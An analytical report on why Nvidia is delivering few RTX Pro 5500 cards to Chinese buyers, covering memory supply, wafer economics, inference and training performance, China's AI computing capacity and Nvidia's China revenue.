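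A new product is also at a disadvantage in this market. Burke and colleagues write that manufacturers have committed more of their output to long-term contracts with fewer customers. Nvidia is one of the world's largest memory buyers and surely has such contracts, but it probably signed them before it knew that China wanted 6 million cards with 84 GB each.

However, manufacturers could also make enough GDDR7 for the Chinese order over a year or two if Nvidia paid them enough to make less of something else. World DRAM production is very roughly 30 billion GB a year, and the order would take less than 2% of it. 정 wrote in December that Nvidia planned to make 6 million of the cards over the following one to two years, so Nvidia seems to expect that it can get the memory.

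No one reported to know about the orders has publicly blamed memory for the shortage of this card. That explanation is an inference from the quantities and the state of the market, both of which support it.

### What the card does not need

The RTX Pro 5500 avoids two of the worst bottlenecks in AI hardware because it uses neither HBM nor the advanced packaging that connects HBM to a processor. Only a few factories can do this packaging. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

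Nvidia took the same approach with its earlier card for China. In 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia to launch cheaper Blackwell AI chip for China* reported that the planned card would use GDDR7 memory and not need CoWoS packaging, making it simpler and cheaper to manufacture.

This weakens the argument that the card takes capacity from data-center chips. If Nvidia has too little HBM or packaging to make more B300s, it can't use extra 4-nanometer wafers for them. It could use those wafers for RTX Pro 5500s without making fewer B300s, as long as it could get the GDDR7.

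### What a wafer earns

Nvidia would earn somewhat more from a wafer of data-center chips. Jensen Huang told CNBC in March 2024 that a Blackwell data-center chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The table uses that range for the B300, although the B300 came later, has more memory and may cost more. The RTX 5090 figures use the card's launch price of $1,999. All the figures assume that every chip on the wafer works.

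| | RTX Pro 5500 | B300 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $11,400 | $30,000 to $40,000 | $1,999 |
| Processor chips in each | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Products per wafer | 70 | About 32 | 70 |
| Revenue per wafer | $800,000 | $960,000 to $1.28 million | $140,000 |
| Memory | 84 GB GDDR7 | 288 GB HBM | 32 GB GDDR7 |
| Revenue per GB of memory | $136 | $104 to $139 | $62 |

A wafer of B300s brings in 20% to 60% more revenue than a wafer of RTX Pro 5500s. The difference in profit could be smaller, because B300s need expensive HBM and advanced packaging, or larger, because Nvidia may have to share part of the $11,400 with board makers and distributors. Nvidia also sells networking equipment and complete systems to the customers who buy accelerators, which makes those customers more valuable.

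If Nvidia has to choose between the two, this is a good reason to make the B300 first, but it does not justify leaving the Chinese order unfilled when capacity is available. The card sells for $11,400. At $20,000 per wafer, its processor costs Nvidia about $290, or $360 if only 80% of the chips work. Even with expensive memory, a board and a cooler, the card is almost certainly very profitable.

The comparison with the RTX 5090 is more lopsided. The same 672 GB of GDDR7 is enough for 21 RTX 5090s, which would sell for about $42,000 at the launch price, or eight RTX Pro 5500s, which would sell for about $91,000. The memory manufacturer would have to change what it makes before Nvidia could switch, because the RTX 5090 uses 2 GB chips and the RTX Pro 5500 uses 3 GB chips. Nvidia would still make much more money by building fewer gaming cards and more RTX Pro 5500s.

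### Other buyers of the same chip

Gamers, engineers and companies outside China also want cards with the GB202. According to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, one of these cards, the RTX 5090, reached $5,300 on South Korea's grey market in 2026, more than two and a half times its launch price.

Some of the demand for other GB202 cards does not compete directly with the Chinese order, because Nvidia sorts finished chips by how many of their blocks work. The RTX Pro 5500 needs 170 working blocks, the RTX Pro 6000 needs 188 and the RTX Pro 5000 needs 110. A chip with 150 can therefore become an RTX Pro 5000 but not an RTX Pro 5500. The RTX 5090 competes most directly because it also needs 170.

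The profit figures suggest that Nvidia would give up RTX 5090s before RTX Pro 5500s. In September, Tom's Hardware similarly described the new card as an overhaul of the RTX 5090 that put AI profits ahead of gaming. Nvidia may not want to abandon gamers completely, since they were its main customers for most of its history and could switch to AMD. But demand for gaming cards is a poor explanation for the RTX Pro 5500 shortage, because the Pro 5500 sells for more than five times as much.

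The RTX Pro 6000 is a more serious competitor for the same 3 GB memory chips. Each card needs 96 GB of them, and Nvidia can sell it outside China without slowing it down to meet the export rules.

### Nvidia's explanation

Nvidia's spokesperson did not explain why the company was making so few RTX Pro 5500s. The spokesperson blamed "outdated" US export controls and China's import limits for holding back American companies in general.

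US controls affect demand for the card more than supply, because they keep Chinese buyers from getting better Nvidia chips. The controls are an important reason the order is so large and Nvidia can fill so little of it.

Nvidia could also argue that the controls waste its wafers. The 6 million cards have a combined memory bandwidth of about 8.4 million terabytes per second. About 1.05 million B300s would match that, and they would need some 33,000 wafers instead of 86,000. But those B300s would also need about 300 million GB of HBM and a lot of advanced packaging, both of which AI companies elsewhere are already competing for. Without the controls, the B300 would probably have been in short supply instead of the RTX Pro 5500.

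Chinese policy affected supply more directly. In 2025, China's internet regulator made companies stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their existing orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia also reportedly cut that year's production of the B40, probably another name for the same China-market card, from between 1.5 and 2 million to 900,000. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly cuts B40 AI GPU production* attributed the cut to Chinese companies' preference for other chips, including the RTX 5090 and Chinese-made ones.

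The Chinese government remained unpredictable in 2026. It blocked imports of the RTX 5090 D V2, the second version of Nvidia's gaming card for China, while Huang was visiting Beijing, The Next Web reported. Until the industry ministry's signal in late September, Nvidia would have taken a risk by reserving wafers and memory for millions of cards that the government might turn away.

If another sudden ban stopped sales to China, Nvidia could still sell the RTX Pro 5500 in other countries, or use the GB202 and the GDDR7 in other cards. It had no such choice with the H20, and took a $4.5 billion charge after the 2025 licence requirement. Fear of a ban could make Nvidia cautious about building finished cards, but it is a weaker reason not to order the parts.

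### Which causes have the best evidence

The table ranks the explanations for Nvidia's low output by how well the evidence supports them. US controls rank low because they mainly affect demand.

| Rank | Cause | Period it best explains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late orders and long production times | Up to March 2027 | Strong: the reported dates match the time needed to make the cards |
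| 2 | Shortage of GDDR7 | 2027 | Fairly strong: the order needs an enormous amount, but no source close to it has named memory |
| 3 | Priority for Rubin and other data-center chips | 2027 | Moderate: two anonymous sources expect it, but Rubin uses another process |
| 4 | Uncertainty about Chinese import policy | Up to mid-2027 | Moderate: Beijing stopped earlier purchases and changed its position late |
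| 5 | Demand for other GB202 cards | 2027 | Weak for gaming cards, somewhat better for the RTX Pro 6000 |
| 6 | US export controls | None directly | Weak: the card reportedly needs no licence |
| 7 | TSMC physically unable to make enough chips | None | Very weak: the whole November order needs about 4% to 5% of a year's output |

Whether memory should rank above Rubin as a cause is debatable, and someone who gives more weight to testimony than to arithmetic would reverse the order. Rubin also contributes to the memory shortage. It uses large amounts of HBM, so its success leaves memory manufacturers with less capacity for GDDR7, even if it uses no wafers that would otherwise go to the GB202.

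Events in 2027 should help show whether TSMC's capacity or the supply of memory is the main limit. If it is TSMC's capacity, supplies of the card should improve as the new 3-nanometer factories in Taiwan and Arizona open and TSMC has less need to convert older lines. If it is memory, those factories will make little difference, and Nvidia can make many more RTX Pro 5500s only by making fewer of its other cards or paying more for GDDR7.

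## What the shortfall means for Chinese AI computing

The shortfall will probably slow Chinese AI services a little in 2027, though much less than the headlines suggest. The 60,000 cards that buyers expected by early March have about as much computing power as 18,000 H200s, which is less than 1% of the AI computing power China already has. The full order of 6 million cards would increase that computing power by about two-thirds, but the buyers had little chance of getting so many soon. The shortfall leaves Chinese chipmakers with less competition, but they cannot make enough chips either.

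### An eight-card server

A company using the RTX Pro 5500 for inference would probably put eight cards in each server. Together they have 672 GB of memory and can read about 11.2 terabytes from it per second. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB and can read 38.4 terabytes per second.

Qwen3-235B-A22B, an Alibaba model from April 2025 that anyone can download, fits on both servers. It has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for any one token. Each layer contains 128 groups of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them.

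At one byte per parameter, a server with a single user has to read 22 GB for each token. If all eight cards read their shares at the same time, the RTX Pro 5500 server can produce at most 508 tokens per second (11,184 GB per second divided by 22 GB), and the H200 server 1,745. The real speeds are much lower because the cards have to combine their results twice in each of the model's 94 layers, or 188 times per token. If each exchange takes 30 microseconds over PCI Express and 10 over NVLink, the RTX Pro 5500 server falls to about 130 tokens per second and the H200 server to about 410.

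Companies care more about how many users a server can handle at once. In each round, the server generates one token for every user. Different users' tokens need different experts, so a busy server reads nearly all 235 GB per round. It also reads each conversation's working memory, which is about 1 GB for 10,000 tokens of text. With 400 conversations of that length, it reads about 635 GB per round.

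| | Eight RTX Pro 5500s | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory left after loading the model | 437 GB | 893 GB |
| Time to read 635 GB | 57 milliseconds | 17 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for each of 400 users | 18 | 60 |
| Tokens per second in total | 7,000 | 24,000 |

These are upper limits, but they show why bandwidth matters so much. Each token needs about 44 billion operations, two for every active parameter. Even if Nvidia has slowed the card to meet the export limit, eight cards could do the multiplications for 400 tokens in about 4 milliseconds. They would spend most of the other 53 milliseconds waiting for data from memory.

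Eighteen tokens per second is fast enough for a chatbot. The card is less suitable for AI agents and models that generate long chains of reasoning, because the user has to wait for thousands of tokens before getting an answer.

The card is also expensive for its performance. Eight cards cost about $91,000 at the reported price. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers for about $27,000 per H200, or $216,000 for eight. In this example, the H200s generate about 45% more text per dollar spent on chips, and they would still generate more per dollar if the buyer also paid the 25% US duty.

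### Why slow links waste time in training

To train a model on several cards, engineers often split each layer among the cards. Each card calculates part of the layer's result, and the cards must add these parts together before any can start on the next layer. They do the same for each layer, in reverse order, when they calculate the corrections to the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs 1,120 GB of memory, so the company could split the layers evenly between two servers with eight RTX Pro 5500s each. If the model represents each token with 8,192 two-byte numbers, a batch of 8,192 tokens produces about 134 MB of results each time the cards combine them. The cards do this four times per layer, or 160 times per server. With a common method, each card sends 1.75 times the 134 MB each time, for a total of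 about 38 GB per batch.

That takes about 0.6 seconds over PCI Express and 0.08 seconds over an H200's NVLink. The calculations take about 1.45 seconds on an RTX Pro 5500 slowed for export and 0.43 seconds on an H200, if both run at half their maximum speed. The RTX Pro 5500 therefore spends 29% of its time exchanging data, and the H200 spends 16%. Engineers can reduce this delay by having a card calculate and send data at the same time, but a card can't start on a layer before the previous layer's results arrive.

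With data exchanges included, the H200 is nearly four times as fast as the RTX Pro 5500, compared with 3.3 times for calculations alone. A company would need about 39,000 RTX Pro 5500s to match 10,000 H200s, and they would have to exchange data between thousands of servers. More cards also means more breakdowns. If each card fails once in five years on average, one of the 39,000 fails about every 70 minutes, and a failure can halt the whole run until engineers restart it from a saved copy.

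Training is still possible. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, versions of the H100 with slower links, which Nvidia sold in China until late 2023. Based on computing power alone, the same job would take about 9.3 million chip-hours on RTX Pro 5500s, or six and a half days on 60,000 of them. Even if slow links made the cards only a quarter as efficient, the run would take less than a month. But the first 60,000 cards will go to many buyers, and leading models now need far more training than DeepSeek-V3 did.

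### How many H200s the cards are worth

Analysts usually compare chips by computing power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, measures chips in "H100-equivalents", meaning a chip's maximum speed on 8-bit numbers divided by an H100's. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same computing power, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

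The RTX Pro 5500's computing power depends on whether Nvidia slowed the card for export, as it probably did. At a TPP of 4,750, the card would have 30% of an H200's computing power. At the hardware's full speed, it would have about 46%. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* gives the card 680 tensor cores, the same number as the RTX 5090. PNY's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition* lists 4,000 trillion AI operations per second for the next model up, which has 24,064 ordinary cores. Scaled down to the 5500's 21,760 cores, that is about 3,600 trillion. The advertised figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so dividing by four gives an ordinary 8-bit speed of about 900 trillion.

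| RTX Pro 5500 cards | H200s by memory bandwidth | H200s by computing power, if slowed for export | H200s by computing power, if not slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (expected by early March 2027) | 17,500 | 18,000 | 27,000 |
| 700,000 (one buyer's projection to the end of 2027) | 204,000 | 210,000 | 320,000 |
| 6 million (the November order) | 1.75 million | 1.8 million | 2.7 million |

The bandwidth and computing-power figures differ most if Nvidia did not slow the card. The GB202 is a fast processor with fairly slow memory, so it compares better with an H200 in computing power than in bandwidth. Slowing the processor to meet the TPP limit removes nearly all of that difference, so the middle two columns almost match.

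Whether computing power or memory bandwidth matters more depends on the task. When a user sends a long document, the server can process all of its tokens together, so it reads the model's parameters once and does a very large number of multiplications. Computing power limits the speed of this stage. The server then writes the answer token by token, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it can do so. A service that summarizes long reports in a few sentences therefore depends more on computing power than a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions does.

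Advertised speeds can make the card look closer to the H200 than it is, because the card's figure is for 4-bit calculations and the H200's is for 8-bit calculations, with no faster 4-bit mode. A card advertised at 3,600 trillion calculations per second would have 91% of the H200's 3,958 trillion, so 6 million cards would seem equivalent to 5.5 million H200s. A company that runs its models in 4-bit form does benefit from the newer card, since each parameter also takes up half as much memory as in 8-bit form. Even then, a card slowed for export would have only 60% of an H200's computing power.

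### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that China had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, counting chip shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and computers rented from Western companies. The first 60,000 cards would increase that total by 0.7%, the 700,000 by 8% and the full order by 67%.

A second article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how much computing Chinese AI services need and arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers didn't share their numbers until both had finished, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate depends on the assumption that only 20% of China's AI chips are working at any moment. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30%, it would be 1.9 million.

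Estimates from the research group Epoch AI imply a somewhat lower total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. On that basis, the 700,000 cards would add about 10%, and the full order 90%.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated from customs records that about 10% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

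The whole Chinese order would provide about as much computing power as OpenAI alone used in 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates at 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

### Chinese-made chips

Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, sells an inference chip, the Ascend 950PR, at a price close to the RTX Pro 5500's. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the version with faster memory would cost about 70,000 yuan, or a little over $10,000. The table is based on the specifications Huawei announced in September 2025 and on the assumption that Nvidia slowed its card for export.

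| | RTX Pro 5500 | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 84 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | About 594 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| Link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| Price | $11,400 | About $10,400 |

The Huawei chip's listed specifications are better in every row. Companies still want the Nvidia card partly because of software. Most AI programs run on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and engineers may need months to adapt a complicated service to Huawei's. Epoch AI also cautions that Huawei's chips may not reach their advertised speeds.

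Another reason is that Huawei can't make enough of them. It planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, according to the same Reuters report. Those would equal about 380,000 H100s in computing power, nearly twice as much as the 700,000 Nvidia cards that one buyer expected China to receive by the end of 2027. So this one Huawei product may matter more to China's computing supply than the RTX Pro 5500. But at that rate, Huawei would need almost five years to match the computing power of the full Nvidia order.

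Other Chinese companies make fewer AI chips than Huawei. The market research firm IDC counted about 1.65 million Chinese-made AI chips sold in China in 2025. Huawei sold 812,000 of them, Alibaba's chip division T-Head sold 265,000, and Cambricon, a specialist AI chip designer in Beijing, sold 116,000. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon hoped to make about 500,000 in 2026. These counts include both powerful and weak chips, so they are a poor measure of computing power.

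Manufacturing is the main obstacle. Huawei and Cambricon depend on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it has to use older ones that require more steps and leave more defects. According to Bloomberg, only about a fifth of Cambricon's most advanced chips were usable. TSMC would consider that share far too low for a product in volume production.

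Memory is the other obstacle. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and Chinese companies are still learning to make it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The figure could fall even if Huawei's output grows, as long as Nvidia's grows faster.

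Huawei's largest projects show the same gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

T-Head has an advantage over Cambricon because its parent company, Alibaba, is also a huge customer. Alibaba can adapt its own models to T-Head's chips without having to persuade an outside buyer to do so. It still joined the rush for Nvidia's cards, which suggests that T-Head could not supply everything it needed. Radar Digital reports that T-Head, Huawei and Cambricon all face manufacturing limits and have trouble getting advanced components.

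### H200s, rented chips and diverted chips

H200s would help Chinese companies much more than the RTX Pro 5500 if Nvidia could deliver them. In the first half of 2026, US officials cleared seven Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 525,000 in total. That many H200s would have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million RTX Pro 5500s, and they would also have fast links for training.

Nvidia had delivered none of the H200s by May. Some apparently reached Hong Kong in the summer, but Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December. The number delivered in between is not public. Nash mentions documents showing that the Trump administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, but the H200's history shows that approval doesn't guarantee delivery. The buyers can't count on the remaining chips while Congress is preparing stricter rules.

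Renting computers abroad may already give Chinese companies more computing power than the RTX Pro 5500 will in 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud providers. The range is wide because the providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Even the lowest figure is more than three times what 700,000 RTX Pro 5500s would provide.

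Computers rented abroad are better suited to training models than to serving users in China. A company can train a model in Malaysia and bring home only the finished parameters. To run a Chinese chatbot there, it would have to send users' conversations across the border, which Chinese data law restricts, and each answer would take slightly longer to arrive. The RTX Pro 5500 complements these rented computers because it is better suited to serving users than to training. New US limits on renting could therefore hurt Chinese training even if Nvidia delivered every card.

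Chips diverted to China in breach of US rules are probably another large source of computing power. Epoch AI's estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nash reports that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies, alongside the federal investigations into rerouting.

### Does the shortage slow Chinese AI services?

Nobody could have delivered 6 million cards by March, so the shortfall is better measured against Nvidia's reported September plan of about 2 million cards a year for China. If China receives 700,000 by the end of 2027, it will be 1.3 million short of that plan. The missing cards would have about as much computing power as 390,000 H100s, or 14% of ChinaTalk's total.

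That is a noticeable loss, but demand is growing so fast that the loss amounts to a short delay. The number of tokens that AI services process worldwide has grown about fivefold a year, according to ChinaTalk. If China's need for computing power grew at the same rate, it would rise by 14% in about a month. If it only doubled each year, the same rise would take a little over two months.

Users would probably notice the shortage as stricter usage limits, slower answers at busy times or a switch to smaller models. Companies that can't buy more hardware have a strong incentive to make their software more efficient. Smaller cloud customers may suffer more than ByteDance's or Alibaba's own users, because a company short of chips will probably serve its own products first.

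The price of the older RTX Pro 6000D has doubled, which points to a real shortage. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese inference needs only about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, less than a tenth of the country's total, so China may already have enough chips. But many of the others may be in transit, waiting for installation or reserved for busy hours, and companies can't use chips sitting in another company's warehouse. ChinaTalk also describes parts of its estimate as guesswork.

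The shortage may affect training more than the RTX Pro 5500's own weakness at training suggests. A company with enough of the cards could run its chatbots on them and move better chips from inference to training. ChinaTalk estimates that China uses about 128,000 H100-equivalents mainly for training. The 700,000 cards would provide 210,000, so moving even a third of the chips they replaced would increase the training pool by more than half. The benefit would be smaller in practice because many of the chips now used for inference are H20s, which are also poor at training. Still, freeing chips for training is a good reason for leading AI developers to want the card, so the shortage could delay new models as well as existing services.

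### Does the shortage help Chinese chipmakers?

A company that can't get an RTX Pro 5500 may buy an Ascend 950PR instead, since the prices are close and both chips are meant for inference. The Chinese government also wants companies to make that choice.

In the short term, however, the shortage can't do much to raise Chinese chipmakers' output. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, losing a competitor doesn't help it make more. 권 notes that Chinese companies still struggle to close the technology gap because they lack access to advanced manufacturing equipment. The Nvidia shortage doesn't give them that access. But Huawei could charge higher prices or ask customers to pay in advance, and use the money to expand.

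The shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips now. Many could have put off that work if Nvidia had delivered 2 million cards in 2027. The longer-term effect is that once a company such as Tencent has adapted a service, its next Huawei order is much easier, and Nvidia has to offer a clearly better product to win the service back.

Investors seem to have thought Nvidia's cards would hurt Chinese chipmakers. Shares of Chinese AI chip companies fell on 28 September 2026, the first trading day after The Information reported that Beijing intended to approve purchases of the RTX Pro 5500. The report should have had little effect if investors had been sure that Chinese chipmakers would still sell everything they made at the same prices.

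But the fall is weak evidence. It happened on one day, shortly before a week-long national holiday, and some Chinese investors sell shares before such holidays to avoid holding them while the market is closed. It also provides little information about Huawei, which is not listed, or T-Head, which belongs to Alibaba. Share prices reflect expected profits, so investors may have feared lower prices for Chinese chips without expecting fewer sales.

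Investors also did not yet know how few of the cards Nvidia could deliver. If the prospect of Nvidia's cards caused the fall, the later reports of a shortage should have reversed some of it. But many other things affect chip shares over several weeks, so even a full recovery would be hard to attribute to the shortage.

The shortage probably helps Chinese chipmakers more than it hurts Chinese AI users, because the users lose a month or two of growth while the chipmakers may gain customers for years. That depends on whether Huawei and the others can increase production. If they can't get enough memory or make enough usable chips, companies that adapt their software to Chinese hardware will still have to wait for chips, from Huawei instead of Nvidia.

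## What the shortfall means for Nvidia's China business

The shortfall makes almost no difference to Nvidia's total revenue. The first 60,000 cards would bring in about $0.7 billion, or half a percent of the $130 billion in revenue Nvidia expects in a single quarter. The card matters much more to Nvidia's business in China, because sales to Chinese companies had fallen to less than 6% of revenue by the spring of 2026. Nvidia can sell much of the manufacturing capacity for the unfilled cards to other customers, so most of the unfilled order is not lost revenue. The larger risk is that Chinese customers leave, or that the US or Chinese government stops the sales.

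### What counts as China business

Nvidia earns money from Chinese demand in several ways. In China, it sells data center accelerators, most of which need a US licence, and networking equipment. It also sells gaming and workstation cards there, including the RTX Pro 5500. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips outside China, in data centers they own or rent.

Nvidia's filings do not report these sales separately. They give one figure for customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, wherever the products go, according to the annual filing reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. The figure therefore includes cards that ByteDance buys for a site in Malaysia, but not cards it rents from an American cloud company, because Nvidia sold those to an American customer. It can also include chips that nobody in China uses, such as those in computers that Lenovo and other Chinese manufacturers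 sell abroad.

### Revenue from Chinese companies

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of calendar 2025. The annual figures come from edgar.tools, and the quarterly figure comes from OpenCapital's *Nvidia NVDA Business Segments*, which extracts data from the company's filings.

| Period | Revenue from Chinese companies | Nvidia's total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
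| Fiscal 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| February to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 5.6% |

Chinese companies' share of Nvidia's revenue fell so far mainly because Nvidia's other sales grew quickly. In fiscal 2026, revenue from Chinese companies fell by 21%, while total revenue rose by 65%.

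Nearly half of the $19.7 billion came in the first quarter of that year, which ended just after the US began requiring a licence for the H20. Over the next three quarters, Chinese companies spent about $3.3 billion a quarter on average.

The $4.6 billion in early 2026 was a partial recovery. None of it came from accelerators for data centers in China, according to *nvda showcase*, a dashboard based on Nvidia's filings. Gaming and workstation cards probably don't explain all of it either, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centers was only $6.4 billion that quarter, and Chinese companies would have had to account for 71% of that. Some of the money was therefore probably for networking equipment, for data centers abroad or for computers that Chinese manufacturers sold to foreign customers.

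Huang has reportedly said that US export controls effectively wiped out Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-center chips. In October 2025 he said it had fallen from 95% to zero. He was talking about new sales, since Chinese companies still use many Nvidia chips they bought earlier.

In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that licensed H200 sales to customers in China made up less than 1% of data-center revenue in the quarter to July. That revenue was $89 billion, so the H200 sales came to less than $890 million. At the reported asking price of $27,000 per chip, Nvidia sold at most about 33,000 of the 525,000 chips that US officials had cleared.

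### The November results

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data-center products. It forecast $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the following quarter and assumed no data-center compute revenue from China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). "Compute" means processors and the systems built around them, not networking equipment.

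Nvidia had made the same assumption in August, when Kress cited geopolitical uncertainty. It then forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and earned $7.8 billion more than that. The 700,000 RTX Pro 5500s that one buyer expected China to receive by the end of 2027 would also bring in about $7.8 billion, but over more than a year.

Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers also reached $390 billion in the October quarter, according to 财联社's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of the earnings call. They were $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July. Nvidia attributed the increase up to July mainly to memory in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

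If the RTX Pro 5500 has Nvidia's overall gross margin of about 75%, 6 million cards would cost roughly $17 billion to make. That is about 4% of the commitments, so Nvidia could easily afford to build the whole order. But the published totals don't separate the GDDR7 that the card needs from HBM.

财联社's list of the main points from the November call mentions neither the RTX Pro 5500 nor sales to China. According to the list, when products are scarce, Nvidia charges all customers the same price and gives priority to those whose data centers are ready and whose funding is in place.

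If Nvidia applies this policy to the RTX Pro 5500, a buyer gains little by exaggerating its order. ByteDance would probably also receive cards before Tansun or Yoozoo, which still have to raise most of the money. But Nvidia described the policy when discussing data centers, and may let distributors divide up workstation cards as they like.

### Where the card would appear in the accounts

Nvidia divides its revenue into two markets, Data Center and Edge Computing. The RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation card, so it would belong to Edge Computing, which Nvidia defines as devices such as PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots and cars. Nvidia's formal accounting segments are instead Graphics and Compute & Networking, and the card would almost certainly belong to Graphics.

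The forecast excludes only data-center compute revenue from China, so it could include sales of the RTX Pro 5500. Nvidia has not disclosed whether the $130 billion includes any.

Nvidia could conceivably sort these sales by customer instead of by product, which would make them Data Center revenue and put them outside the forecast. Its Data Center market includes a group called Hyperscale, which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, a description that fits Alibaba and Tencent. But Nvidia has a strong reason not to do this. The card's export status probably depends on its being a workstation product, and reporting billions of dollars of sales as data-center revenue would be evidence against that.

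The classification would also make Nvidia's market share misleading. ByteDance could install hundreds of thousands of the cards in its data centers while Nvidia continued to report almost no data-center chip sales in China.

The forecast ends on 31 January 2027, too early to show much about the card, because the buyers expected the first large batch around February. If Nvidia sold 10,000 cards by the end of January, they would add $114 million, or less than 0.1% of the forecast, which has a margin of error of $3.9 billion in either direction. Nvidia may record some sales before the buyers receive the cards, because it can sell to a distributor first, but revenue from even all 60,000 would be well within that margin.

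The cards should be easier to see in the Edge Computing figures for later quarters. Nvidia's revenue outside Data Center was about $8.2 billion in the October quarter, according to a calculation in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Revenue from the first 60,000 cards would equal about 8% of that. If Nvidia reached its reported September plan of 500,000 cards a quarter for China, they would add $5.7 billion a quarter and increase Edge Computing revenue by about 70%. An increase that large would show in Nvidia's results, so investors will be able to check the plan even if the company never publishes a delivery figure.

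A smaller increase in Edge Computing revenue would be weaker evidence, because that revenue was already growing before the RTX Pro 5500 came out. Nvidia attributed that growth to strong sales of other Blackwell workstation products.

### What the cards could earn

Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. If it meets its forecast for the current quarter, fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion, and 75% growth would bring that to about $740 billion. The table compares several delivery estimates with the $740 billion figure and with Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue from all Chinese companies.

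| Cards delivered to China | Revenue at $11,400 each | Compared with fiscal 2026 revenue from Chinese companies | Compared with expected total revenue in fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (expected by early March 2027) | $0.7 billion | 3% | 0.1% |
| 700,000 (one buyer's projection to the end of 2027) | $8 billion | 41% | 1.1% |
| 2 million (a year of Nvidia's September plan) | $23 billion | 116% | 3.1% |
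| 6 million (the November order) | $68 billion | 348% | 9.2% |

Nvidia's revenue would be somewhat lower if board makers and distributors kept part of the $11,400. If they kept 10%, Nvidia would receive $7.2 billion for the 700,000 cards.

For most investors, the difference between 700,000 cards and 2 million is small. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, which adds about $21 billion to expected revenue, nearly as much as 2 million RTX Pro 5500s would bring in. The difference matters more to the people who run Nvidia's China business, because 2 million cards would more than double sales there from their fiscal 2026 level.

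The card is probably also more profitable than the alternatives Nvidia can sell in China. S&P Global (2026) puts the gross margin on Nvidia's gaming products at about 58% in the July quarter, compared with 75% for the whole company. The RTX Pro 5500 sells for far more than the RTX 5090, so its margin is likely much higher than 58%. Kress said that H200 sales to China lowered Nvidia's overall margin. She did not explain why, but the US government's 25% duty may be part of the reason if Nvidia absorbs some of it.

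### Why most of the unfilled order is not lost revenue

An unfilled order costs Nvidia money only if Nvidia could have built the product and did not use the same parts for something else. In August Kress said customers wanted more than Nvidia could make, and that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. Nvidia will therefore be able to sell almost anything it makes in 2027.

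Whether Nvidia gains or loses by refusing the Chinese buyers depends on what it makes instead. A wafer of B300s brings in more revenue than a wafer of RTX Pro 5500s, but a wafer of RTX 5090s brings in about $660,000 less.

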